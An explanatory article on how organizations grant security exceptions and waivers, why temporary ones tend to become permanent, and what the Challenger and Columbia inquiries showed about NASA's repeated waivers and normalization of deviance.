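# Security exceptions and waivers, and how temporary ones become permanent

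## How organizations grant exceptions to security rules

A security exception is permission, from someone with authority, not to follow a stated security rule. Many organizations call it a waiver or an exemption. Companies, universities and government agencies write rules about who may log in to which machine, how fast staff must install software updates, and which connections may enter or leave the network. They then let particular teams depart from particular rules, usually for a limited time and usually on condition that the team adds some other protection. A temporary exception has an end date or an end condition. A standing exception either never had an end date or is still in force after its end date or its reason has passed.

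International guidance treats granting exceptions as routine. ISO 27001 is a widely used standard for managing information security, and ISO 27002 is its companion guide to individual security measures. The current edition of ISO 27002 (ISO/IEC, 2022) includes procedures for exemptions and exceptions in its short list of what an organization's top-level security policy should contain.

### Why rules need exceptions

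The people who write a rule cannot foresee every machine and project it will cover. This is clearest with old systems, such as a laboratory instrument that is still needed but runs on software nobody can update. The University of Texas at Austin, which revised its process in November 2026, accepts a legacy system that is due to be retired as grounds for an exception. It also accepts cases where immediate compliance would disrupt critical operations, where another solution protects equally well, or where the owner lacks the resources to comply. If a team has found something better than the rule requires, the university also grants an exception until it can review the solution and update its standard.

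Researchers also request exceptions, since they often need tools that the central IT department neither supports nor anticipated. The University of Louisville's *Policy Exception Management Process* allows exceptions for a justifiable business or research purpose. GitLab, which makes software for developers, uses nearly the same wording in its *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process*.

Organizations disagree about what counts as a need for an exception. Washington University in St. Louis's *114 Information Security Exceptions* rules out requests based on convenience or personal preference. The council that writes the security standard for payment cards is stricter. *All About INFI*, a set of its slides by O'Connor and Bloomfield, rules out both business convenience and poor planning as reasons for an alternative protection. That would exclude many urgent requests, because a team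 that discovers a blocked connection in the week of its launch has usually planned badly. In Austin, the same team could argue that complying now would disrupt critical operations.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose such a team is about to launch a service that partner companies must reach through a network port the firewall blocks. A port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts one kind of connection, and a firewall filters traffic between a network and the outside. Probably nobody judged this port dangerous. One control in the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, has the firewall refuse all traffic except what the organization has approved. So some firewall exceptions are just the normal way of letting wanted traffic in, and a long list of them does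 not by itself show that a network is badly run.

The team starts with a form. In Austin, the form for a machine reachable from the internet asks for:

- the responsible owner and the business need
- each address and each exposed service
- the type of data involved
- the risk and the proposed protections
- a review date and an expiry date

Texas A&M University asks anyone requesting a security exception to describe the business impact of a refusal. The Indiana Office of Technology's *Exceptions Management Policy*, which covers the state's agencies, requires a plan for returning to compliance, including a planned date and a statement of whether existing resources will cover the work.

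Security staff then assess the risk by asking who could reach the port, what software answers on it, and what an intruder could get to from there. WashU promises a final assessment within two to three weeks in its *Policy 114 Information Security Exceptions*. Weber State University's *Policy Exception* says that the security office considers requests at a monthly meeting, and that a request that raises questions may have to wait for the next one.

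The next step is a compensating control, a substitute protection for the period in which the team does not meet the normal rule. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a network interface has a flaw that the vendor has not yet fixed. The company puts the machine on a separate segment of its internal network, lets only the devices that need the interface connect to it, and monitors all traffic to it. For the launch team, this would mean opening the port only to the partners' addresses and monitoring the traffic through it. The substitute must also go beyond what the standard already requires. A company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted cannot offer its password-complexity rule as compensation, because the standard already requires complex passwords and complexity does not stop someone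 from reading a password in transit.

Approval usually takes two signatures. At Texas A&M, a dean or vice president signs first, for the unit that wants the exception, and the chief information security officer (CISO) signs last. The general principle, given in ISO/IEC's guide, is that different people should request, approve and implement access. Some organizations allow a refusal to be appealed or overridden. At GitLab, an appeal goes to the legal department for an opinion and then to the chief executive and chief financial officer. Under Kansas ITEC's *Information Security Exception Policy* (2025), a state body that disagrees with a refusal may go ahead anyway if its head assumes the risk in writing.

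After the security office records the approved exception in a register, a network administrator opens the port. The Kansas register includes the nature of the exception, the risk assessment, the compensating controls and a review date.

Illinois State University's *Security Exemption Procedure* describes the final stage in the most detail. When an exemption expires, the system opens a ticket for the security office and emails the department head and the requester. The office then confirms with the owner that the original problem is gone and closes the ticket, or the department files a new request, which restarts the process. A port opened under the exemption stays open until someone closes it, because expiry triggers only the ticket and the emails.

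### The emergency route

An engineer whose payment system fails at two in the morning cannot wait for a three-week assessment. In such emergencies, organizations may let someone on call grant access immediately and have the requester write the justification afterwards. Nested Knowledge, a small company, lists emergencies among its grounds for breaking a security rule and takes exception requests by email or Slack.

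On the normal route, a team must finish its form before it gets its port. The emergency route reverses that order, which matters at least as much as the speed, because a team that already has its port faces no consequences for a missing form until somebody asks about it.

One way to keep temporary access from becoming permanent is to make it expire automatically. *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a compilation of US defence security requirements and NIST guidance, requires systems to automatically disable temporary and emergency accounts within 72 hours. NIST explicitly advises against waiting to remove them until it is convenient for the administrator. But the limit applies only to user accounts, so it would not close a firewall port that an engineer opened during the same emergency.

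Some organizations, at least on paper, don't let anyone use an exception before it is approved. WashU's security office must approve any request to weaken a control before anyone acts on it, and in Austin a pending request does not allow a machine to be exposed to the internet.

### Exceptions, risk acceptances, repair plans and rule changes

People often use "exception," "risk acceptance," "repair plan" and "rule change" interchangeably. An exception lets a named team depart from a named rule. A risk acceptance is an accountable official's recorded decision to leave a known weakness in place, even if the weakness breaks no rule. A repair plan is a commitment to remove the weakness by a certain date. A rule change alters what everyone must do, so a team whose practice the new rule allows no longer needs an exception.

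The US government calls a plan to repair a security weakness a "plan of action and milestones", or POA&M. *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says that staff who find a weakness can either deem the risk unacceptable and write a repair plan, or deem it acceptable and justify that in a "Risk Based Decision", which the agency reviews every year. The agency's handbook for these plans allows 15 days to fix critical weaknesses, 30 for high ones, 90 for moderate ones and 365 for low ones, counting from the day someone identifies the weakness. Once the agency has reported a completion date upward, staff may not change it. If they miss it, the plan is marked "Delayed" and they must give a reason and a new estimate, so the delay stays visible.

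If staff cannot produce a timely plan, CMS lets them ask the authorizing official to accept the risk until a repair is possible. This can replace a weakness's 30-day deadline with a yearly review.

Official vocabulary adds to the confusion. In its 2011 policy the US Department of Homeland Security used "waiver" for a temporary inability to comply, with a repair plan attached, and "exception" for a permanent one. At GitLab and in Indiana, exceptions expire. The US Defense Department's cybersecurity rule for its contractors has its own set of terms, which eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions* lists:

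- An "enduring exception" covers equipment for which full compliance is not feasible, such as medical devices and test equipment. The contractor must document it but owes no repair plan.
- A "temporary deficiency" is a fault with a known fix, available or on the way. It has no standard duration, and the plan that tracks it needs no timeline.
- A POA&M belongs to a formal assessment, and the contractor must finish the repairs within 180 days.

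So under the contractor rule a deficiency can be officially temporary and have no end date.

PCI DSS also has a "customized approach", which resembles an exception but is a way of complying with the standard. A company that prefers to reach a requirement's stated objective by other means designs its own control and has an assessor test it. Compensating controls are for companies that cannot meet a requirement because of a documented technical or business constraint.

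### Length, approver and renewal in published policies

Published policies differ most in how long an exception may last. The *Exception Management Policy* of Kean University, a public university in New Jersey, is typical of those with a one-year limit.

| Organization | Maximum length | Who approves | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Office of Technology | Six months | State CISO or a designee | New request with an updated repair plan; no automatic renewal |
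| Department of Homeland Security (2011, waivers) | Six months, longer in exceptional situations | Component's security chief, then the department's CISO | Same process again; the component's head must approve a total beyond 12 months |
| Kean University | 12 months | Information security; data owners where relevant; chief information officer for high risk | New submission and updated risk analysis, 30 days before expiry |
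| Illinois State University | A "finite period", no figure | Department head, then CISO | New request |
| University of Texas at Austin | No general figure; the requester proposes dates | CISO | For internet-facing machines, the owner renews before expiry |
| GitLab | No figure | Owner of the policy, after the requester's department | New, approved extension request |

Of these four policies, only Indiana's explicitly forbids automatic renewal, but Kean, Illinois State and GitLab require a new request, which has much the same effect. None of the four limits the number of renewals, so an Indiana agency that files a good form every six months can stay out of compliance for a decade without breaking the exceptions policy. Homeland Security at least made repetition harder, since a waiver running past twelve months in total needed the signature of the component's head and was listed in the annual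 security report as a material weakness. The department clearly expected repeats, because the *Waivers and Exceptions Request Form* that US Customs and Border Protection used under the same policy has one box for "Waiver" and another for "Second Waiver".

The major standards let organizations decide most of how they grant exceptions. Under ISO/IEC's guidance on security policies, an organization should have a procedure for exceptions, but the guidance does not specify what the procedure should contain. NIST's requirements for network traffic are more detailed. *SC-7(4)*, Aerospace Corporation's copy of the NIST text, requires an organization to document each exception to its traffic rules, along with the need for it and how long that need will last. The organization must also review its exceptions, as often as it chooses, and remove those no longer supported by an explicit need.

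PCI DSS sets strict requirements for compensating controls but few limits on how long they can last. A compensating control must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, and an assessor must evaluate it thoroughly every year. A company cannot use one to excuse a past lapse, such as a check that staff should have done two quarters ago. The worksheet that companies fill in has six headings (constraints, definition, objective, risk, validation and maintenance), but none for an end date. A control that passes every year can therefore continue indefinitely, which makes sense if it protects as well as the original requirement would have.

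### Three claims to test

People who work in security commonly complain that exceptions pile up and that temporary ones become permanent. This complaint combines three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

1. Exceptions accumulate: organizations grant them faster than they end them, so the number in force grows.
2. Exceptions outlive their reasons: they stay in force after the need that justified them has gone.
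3. Exceptions cause harm: they lead to breaches or accidents that following the rule would have prevented.

An organization can test the claim that exceptions accumulate by counting those in force at two dates and, preferably, also measuring the removal rate, the share of exceptions in force that it ends in a year. Growth in the count alone is weak evidence, because a company that doubles its servers will probably have more exceptions too.

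To show that the reason for an exception no longer applies, someone has to know what the reason was. The exception's age is a poor substitute for knowing this. A ten-year-old exception may still be justified because the instrument it covers cannot take updates, while one that opened a port for a launch loses its justification if the company cancels the launch a week later.

Harm is the hardest of the three to establish. A forgotten open port may go unattacked for years. If an attacker does get in through one, an investigator still has to work out whether the attacker would have found another way in had the port been closed.

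## Why a temporary exception can outlast its reason

Suppose that each year an organization grants *a* exceptions and ends a share *r* of those already in force. When few are in force, it ends fewer than it grants, so the number grows. The same share then amounts to more exceptions, until the organization ends as many each year as it grants. At that point *r* times the number in force equals *a*, so the number settles at *a*/*r*.

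A hypothetical organization grants 40 exceptions a year. If it removes half of those in force each year, the number in force settles at 80. If it removes 5%, the number settles at 800. The average exception lasts 1/*r* years, where *r* is the fraction removed each year, which is two years in the first case and twenty in the second.

| Share removed each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Settles at |
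|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 78 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 5% | 40 | 181 | 321 | 513 | 800 |

At an annual removal rate of 5%, the count takes more than 13 years to get halfway to 800. A low removal rate that never changed could therefore leave the count still climbing after a decade, so such a climb doesn't show that managers have become laxer.

The formula assumes that an old exception is as likely to be removed as a new one, which is probably too optimistic. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) followed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer adds an exclusion, which stops the alerts in one named circumstance. Unlike a waiver, an exclusion isn't signed by an official, but it is also added to solve an immediate problem. Maintainers who removed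 an exclusion usually did so early, and almost never after about two years. If exceptions behave the same way, their number will grow without limit. An organization that ends half of each year's 40 exceptions within two years and never removes the rest will accumulate 20 more every year.

### Why removal is nobody's job

A team that needs a firewall port opened for a launch has a strong reason to file an exception request. After the launch, nobody has a comparable reason to get the port closed. Closing it gains the team nothing and is a risk for the network administrator.

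Some invented numbers show how lopsided that risk is. Say there is a 5% chance that something still uses the port, in which case closing it causes a $50,000 outage. Say there is also a 0.5% chance each year that an intruder gets in through it and does $4 million of damage. Closing the port has a one-time expected cost of $2,500, while leaving it open has an expected cost of $20,000 a year, so the company should close it. But colleagues will trace an outage to the administrator within the hour, while a breach may come years later, when the administrator has another job. An administrator who closes twenty such ports can expect to cause one outage, and nobody will notice that the company's yearly chance of a breach has fallen by about ten percentage points.

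*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a car company engineer's description of this problem. Repenning and Sterman had spent a decade on more than a dozen case studies of why improvement programmes fail, in industries from semiconductors to oil. A team under pressure can raise output at once by skipping maintenance. The equipment takes months to deteriorate, so the shortcut seems harmless at first. When output drops, the team has even less time for maintenance and skips more of it. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap, and they repeatedly saw a temporary push become the normal way of working.

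They studied factories and product development, not security, but a security exception could follow the same pattern. A team gets six months to replace an old server and spends them on features that customers are waiting for. By the end, the server needs more maintenance and the team has made no progress on replacing it. The team then compares filling in a renewal form with doing the migration. If the form takes two hours every six months and the migration takes 300 hours, the team could renew for 75 years before the paperwork took as long as the migration.

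Removing an exception also takes knowledge that is lost over time. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, a maintainer has to know what an exclusion was for, whether the circumstance still exists, and whether anything now depends on it. The person who wrote the launch team's request may have left. Meanwhile, a partner company may have started sending its nightly billing files through the port because it was open. The exception then has a second reason that no one assessed. Closing the port would now cause an outage, so the administrator's fear, perhaps exaggerated in the first month, may be accurate by the third year.

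People usually review a detection rule after it raises an alert, so an exclusion also stops the alerts that would have led someone to reconsider it. One SigmaHQ rule detects programs that load a Windows library for making disk snapshots, which backup software does every day and ransomware does just before encrypting files. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded everything in the Program Files folders. A comment in the rule contains a request for users to replace the folder with the exact programs they run. Three and a half years later the exclusion was unchanged in the public collection.

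### Status quo bias

Even a reviewer with time, knowledge and nothing to fear may favour an exception because it is already there. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one question, some students had inherited cash and had to choose among four investments. Others had the same choices but had inherited a portfolio already largely in one of the investments, and switching cost next to nothing. Of the students who had inherited cash, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of those whose portfolio was already mostly in municipal bonds and 21% of those whose portfolio was mostly in something else.

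Across all the questions of this type, an option's share when it was the status quo was roughly 17 percentage points plus 0.83 times its share when every option was new. An option that half of people would choose afresh gets 59% if it is already in place, and one that only 10% would choose afresh gets 25%. Unpopular options gain the most, so in an exception review, the exceptions that few reviewers would grant today may benefit most from already being in force.

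The students had no money at stake, but the effect seems fairly robust. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with two samples of just over 300 Americans, found strong support for it in three of four scenarios, all but the choice of a car's colour.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions about health plans among Harvard employees. Only about 3% of employees switched plans in a year. That alone is not evidence of bias, because people may stay with a plan they like, so they compared existing employees with new ones, who had no plan to keep. Among people aged 42 to 51, 23% of new enrollees chose the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 43% of those who had first enrolled before 1980. Some of the gap may come from people wanting to keep their doctor, but it is large and appears in every age group.

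### Drift toward the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explains how many sensible local decisions can wear down a whole system's defences. In this model, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, within three boundaries beyond which the organization fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for efficiency, and staff look for ways to save effort. People constantly try small variations, and those that save money or effort tend to stick, so the work as a whole drifts toward the safety boundary.

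Staff often cannot see that boundary, particularly where a system has several layers of defence. Breaching one layer has no immediate, visible effect, and each team's remaining margin depends on what other teams have done to the other layers. Suppose the security office lets the launch team open its port because the machine behind it requires a second login step. A year later, another approver waives that step, believing that the firewall keeps outsiders away. Each approval is reasonable given the information on its form, but together they let anyone with a stolen password log in from the internet.

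Rasmussen finds this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people responsible for vessel design, cargo, passengers and scheduling each economized in their own department, and none of them could see the combined effect. In his model, the safety standard stays fixed while practice moves toward it. In what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, the group's idea of what is acceptable moves too.

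The model's weakness is that it relies heavily on accident reports, which describe organizations that crossed the boundary. It makes drift plausible, but it can't show how many organizations drift part of the way and stop.

### How much a quiet record proves

Every year without an incident makes an exception look safer. It is some evidence of safety, but less than people tend to assume. Suppose each use of an exception carries the same unknown chance *p* of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of *n* uses in a row without disaster is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

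*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After six clean uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 39%. Something that goes wrong 39% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of six clean uses in a row. The bound falls to 9.5% after 30 clean uses and 1% after 300. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a simpler version to surgeons reporting operations with no complications: 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of operations and is above 30.

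The bound is a worst case and shouldn't be used as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The bound on the risk of a serious reaction is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But if doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were fairly sure it was no more than five times as risky, their estimate after 167 patients without a serious reaction should be about 0.02%. Reviewers of security exceptions have prior knowledge too, so after six months without a known incident, they should still estimate a higher risk for a port that exposes outdated software to the whole internet than for one that only two partners can reach.

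A worse difficulty in security is that the chance of disaster changes, and attackers look for weak spots. The risk from an open port may be close to zero for years, then jump on the day someone publishes a flaw in the software behind it. The years without an incident are almost no evidence of how safe the port is after that. There may also be no recorded incidents only because nobody noticed the intruder.

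How easily an attacker can exploit an exception matters more than how long it has gone without trouble, a point Dhananjeyan and Kumaran make about exclusions. If an exclusion covers any program with a certain filename, an attacker only has to rename a file. If it covers a program in a protected system folder, the attacker must first gain permission to write there. Of the exclusions that name a file or folder, 64% were ones an ordinary program could match just by using the right filename.

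An attacker needs only one opening, so the risk of a breach grows with the number of exceptions. If each exception independently carried a 0.1% chance of a breach per year, 80 exceptions would give about an 8% chance of at least one breach a year, and 800 would give about 55%.

### When an exception should last

Old exceptions are not necessarily mistakes, because sometimes the rule is wrong. Rasmussen observes that people almost never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by following every rule. Rule writers consider one task in isolation, while the people doing the work juggle several. Even in nuclear power plants, operators' departures from formal procedure often look quite rational given their workload. If sixty teams hold the same exception to a password rule, the sensible response is probably to rewrite the rule.

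In other cases the rule is sound but compliance is too expensive. A laboratory might pay $400,000 to replace an instrument that can't take updates, or $2,000 a year to keep it on an isolated network until it wears out. Samuelson and Zeckhauser accept that switching costs and the effort of analysing the question again can make it rational to keep an existing choice. Someone who has forgotten why they made a choice may reasonably assume they had good reasons. That assumption becomes dangerous when five reviewers in a row rely on it and the first approver never looked closely.

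Rasmussen argues that working close to a boundary everyone can see may be safer than demanding a wide margin, because wide margins tend to erode unpredictably under pressure. So an open exception with a known owner might be better than a strict rule that staff quietly evade. Some exclusions are also good engineering. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran would keep the 18% of file and folder exclusions that name a specific program in a protected location.

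### Telling neglect from judgment

An exception's age can't separate neglect from judgment, and neither can a signed renewal, because a reviewer can sign without reading.

An organization could adapt the comparison with Harvard's new employees to test its own exceptions. It would give reviewers the facts of existing exceptions, mixed with new requests, without telling them which are which. If the reviewers refuse many of the exceptions that the organization keeps renewing, those exceptions are surviving because they already exist.

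If someone is weighing the risk of each exception, the riskiest ones should end soonest. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran compared exclusions on rules that were the only ones in the collection covering some attack technique with exclusions on rules whose techniques were also covered by other rules. They found no detectable difference in how long the two groups lasted, which is what neglect would produce. The first group had only 71 exclusions, though, so they could have missed a modest difference.

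The most direct evidence of whether people keep exceptions deliberately or through neglect would come from exceptions whose reason ended on a known date, such as the day a company cancelled a launch or retired an instrument. If people are deciding which exceptions to keep, these should end soon after that date, and much sooner than exceptions of the same age whose reason still holds. If people are neglecting them, both groups should end at about the same rate.

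## Accident inquiries: Challenger, Columbia and the 2017 Navy collisions

When a space shuttle breaks up or a destroyer collides with a tanker, investigators can demand documents and question the people who made the decisions. They can trace a waiver from its first approval through every renewal, which hardly anyone does for a waiver that causes no trouble. These waivers were exceptions to safety rules, and the stakes were higher than for most open firewall ports, but the process is much the same for security waivers.

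### Six waivers in six months

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, a primary and a backup.

In June 1985, engineers took apart a booster from an April flight and found that the primary O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) heard testimony that hot gas had eroded the ring by 0.171 inches. The engineers' model had predicted 0.090 inches at worst. The gas had also begun to erode the secondary O-ring. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle in response.

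Under a 1980 Marshall memo, a serious open problem counted as a launch constraint until staff had resolved it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy could still lift the constraint one flight at a time, and he did so for all six flights between July 1985 and mid-January 1986. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the pre-launch review and showing that the earlier reasons for flying still held.

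Each waiver covered only one flight, but this limit didn't help much because the same person imposed the constraint, judged the evidence and granted every waiver.

Mulloy had two technical reasons. Before a launch, technicians checked each joint for leaks by pumping gas between the two rings. At the old pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the putty that shielded the rings from heat could hide a bad primary ring. At 200 pounds, the gas would blow through the putty, so a ring that passed the test did seal. Engineers had also calculated that if a primary ring failed anyway, the secondary would erode by at most 0.075 inches, and rings in tests had survived erosion of 0.125 inches.

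Blowing gas through the putty left holes in it, and during launch those holes focused jets of hot gas on the O-rings. The Presidential Commission found that nozzle joints showed O-ring problems on 12% of flights when technicians tested them at 50 pounds, 56% at 100, and 88% at 200. The compensating control was making the original problem more common. Heat or gas reached the nozzle O-rings on five of the six flights that Mulloy cleared.

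The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak was in a field joint, a type that crews assembled at the launch site. Field joints had also eroded on earlier flights, but NASA had placed no constraint on them, so the six waivers did not directly permit the flaw that destroyed Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the model had failed for one joint, he should have doubted it for the other. If NASA had treated the constraint as a ban, the shuttle would probably have been grounded in January 1986. That would have prevented the accident, but partly by luck, because the constraint was meant for a different joint.

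### What senior officials knew

NASA's rules required managers to report launch constraints to "Level II", the manager of the whole shuttle program in Houston, Arnold Aldrich. Jesse Moore, above him, ran space flight at headquarters. The Presidential Commission found that neither man knew about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness to fly. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the Commission found no mention of O-rings in several inches of readiness paperwork.

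By then even Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Thiokol, which built the boosters, had proposed in December that Marshall stop tracking it there. Mulloy and a colleague rejected the idea, but nobody answered Thiokol's letter, and a clerk entered the proposal as a decision. Mulloy said that he still considered the constraint to be in force and had in effect waived it for Challenger too, which would be a seventh waiver, though no entry records it.

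But headquarters had approved an earlier waiver for the field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work as a backup, which meant the design broke a program rule that a subsystem must survive one failure. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials said he approved it so that the launch could go ahead, but Weeks denied this. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as having a backup long afterwards.

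Weeks's office also received a memo about the failed nozzle ring within three days of the inspection, and Thiokol briefed headquarters on O-ring erosion that August. So people at headquarters knew about the damage, but Moore and Aldrich had not heard that a manager had formally barred launches because of it and then lifted the bar six times.

### Normalization of deviance

In Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, normalization of deviance is the process by which NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more and more of them, until flying with damaged rings was routine. It works as a cycle:

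1. Inspectors find damage that the design did not allow for.
2. Engineers analyse and test it, and conclude that they understand its cause and its limits.
3. Managers accept the damage as a risk, and the shuttle flies again.
4. The shuttle returns safely, and the accepted damage becomes the baseline for judging the next anomaly.

The Commission's evidence shows the cycle repeating over four years.

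| Flight | What inspectors found | Grounds for continuing to fly |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Holes in the putty as the suspected cause, with tests to follow |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated maximum of 0.090 inches; a test ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past primary rings, and heat on a secondary ring for the first time | Brief exposure to the gas, and a backup ring |
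| April 1985 | A primary ring that never sealed, and erosion of the secondary | Higher test pressure, and a new calculation for the secondary ring |

The original designers had expected no erosion. When a commissioner suggested to Mulloy that his criteria for safe flight had risen along with the damage, he agreed. In 1984 the gap between the worst damage engineers expected and the damage they knew a ring could survive was 0.005 inches, or about 5%. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the model used to predict the worst damage was a line through data points that lay up to a factor of two above and below it. The 5% margin was very small compared with that error.

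Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the engineers were not alarmed. Some signals were mixed because a clean flight would follow one with a damaged ring, so the latest fix seemed to have worked. Others were weak because they arose in circumstances so unusual that engineers did not expect them again. The January 1985 launch, for instance, followed what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the signals became routine, and regular erosion seemed to confirm that the booster was behaving as predicted. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says NASA repeatedly widened the bounds of acceptable risk.

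NASA had four tiers of pre-launch review, but the upper tiers depended on the analysis that project engineers sent them. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". An official who sees only the conclusion of an analysis has little to object to, even if nobody is hiding anything.

The same thing could happen to a security exception. Say a company requires teams to install critical software updates within 30 days, and one team gets a waiver for 45. Next year it asks for 60, and the reviewer compares that with 45. After a few more renewals the team is at 120 days, though no reviewer has approved an increase of more than a few weeks. Researchers have since used Vaughan's idea in many fields, and *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reviews its use in high-risk industries.

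### Did the managers know better?

Vaughan originally chose Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how that plan failed in its thirteenth month, when she checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations in the Commission's report against NASA's own procedures and found that all three complied. After working through an archive of more than 122,000 pages and the transcripts of 160 interviews, she concluded that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. Her conclusion deserves some extra trust because she had set out to show the opposite.

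The claim that the managers followed the rules is weaker for the launch constraint. The rules required them to report it to Level II, and they did not. Under the 1980 memo, they also needed reason to conclude that the problem would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy did argue that the higher test pressure would prevent a repeat, but he also described these reviews as a way of flying with an acknowledged chance of one. If everyone at Marshall treated constraints that way, nobody there would have felt that they were breaking a rule. That fits Vaughan's view of how the managers saw their own conduct, but it doesn't show that they followed the written rules.

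According to the harsher account in *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The evidence that they should have known is stronger than the evidence that they knew. Marshall engineers had called the joint design unacceptable in writing in the late 1970s. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his vice president in a memo that a field joint could fail in the same way as the nozzle joint and kill the crew.

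Fewer people at NASA understood the problem than Vaughan suggests. She argues that everyone there knew about the erosion and that what matters is how they judged the risk. But NASA's chief engineer told the Commission that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known that the joint lacked a working backup.

Even the people who tried to stop the launch had gone along with the earlier flights. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, within the range of past experience. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who alerted Marshall's office at the launch site to the cold forecast, had written the December letter proposing to drop the O-ring problem from Marshall's tracking system. Neither man was reckless, so their willingness to continue suggests that the damage had come to seem ordinary.

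Vaughan's account is weakest for the night before the launch. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, but their managers reversed that recommendation. If the managers justified flying on the grounds that conditions stayed within past experience, the same reasoning should have stopped this launch. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, a retrospective in Columbia Magazine, explains that the engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA that the launch was unsafe. But nobody had such data, because no shuttle had flown in that cold, and a safety rule is supposed to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to fly.

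Normalization probably explains the four years of waivers and acceptances better than it explains the final decision. Replacing managers should help prevent a repeat if a few of them knowingly took a bad risk, but if the process made the risk look normal, their successors are likely to take it too.

### Columbia and the waiver purge

The managers responsible for the flawed decisions were transferred or retired early. Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas on its way home, after a piece of insulating foam punched a hole in its left wing during launch. Foam had hit the shuttle on every mission. NASA had repeatedly classed it as an acceptable risk, and a few days after the accident the program's manager said, "We were comfortable with it."

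This is good evidence for Vaughan's view, because the same pattern recurred with different people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with her, but this is not independent confirmation, since she worked on its staff and wrote a chapter of its report.

The board also found that 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle, or 77%, were flying under waivers. More than 36% of those waivers, or over 1,160, had not been reviewed in the past ten years.

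Part of the 77% is probably due to the strictness of the rule rather than to laxity. The program rule that Weeks waived in 1983 required nearly every subsystem to survive a failure, and a spacecraft has too little room and lifting power to carry a spare of everything. If three-quarters of the critical items need a waiver, the rule doesn't fit the shuttle as built. The overdue reviews are harder to excuse, because a waiver that was sensible in 1990 may no longer be so after a decade of flights has shown how the part wears.

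Before the shuttle flew again, NASA spent two years reviewing every waiver. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that the total fell from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Thousands of the waivers covered parts that no longer flew, systems NASA had since redesigned, or procedures it no longer used. Some were duplicates.

Published totals for the shuttle's waivers vary a great deal, because they count different things.

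| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,672 | The newspaper Florida Today, 2003 | Waivers of accepted flaws in critical systems |
| 3,233 | Columbia board, 2003 | Items with waivers whose failure would destroy the shuttle |
| Nearly 6,000 | NASA officials, before the purge | All waivers of engineering and safety requirements |
| About 500 | NASA officials, June 2005 | All waivers left after the purge |

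The first two figures both cover critical parts, but one is almost twice the other, so the newspaper and the board must have defined a waiver or a critical part differently. A single type of problem could also produce hundreds of separate waivers. The board's 3,233 is not directly comparable with the 500 left in 2005, because the first is a count of critical items and the second includes waivers of every kind.

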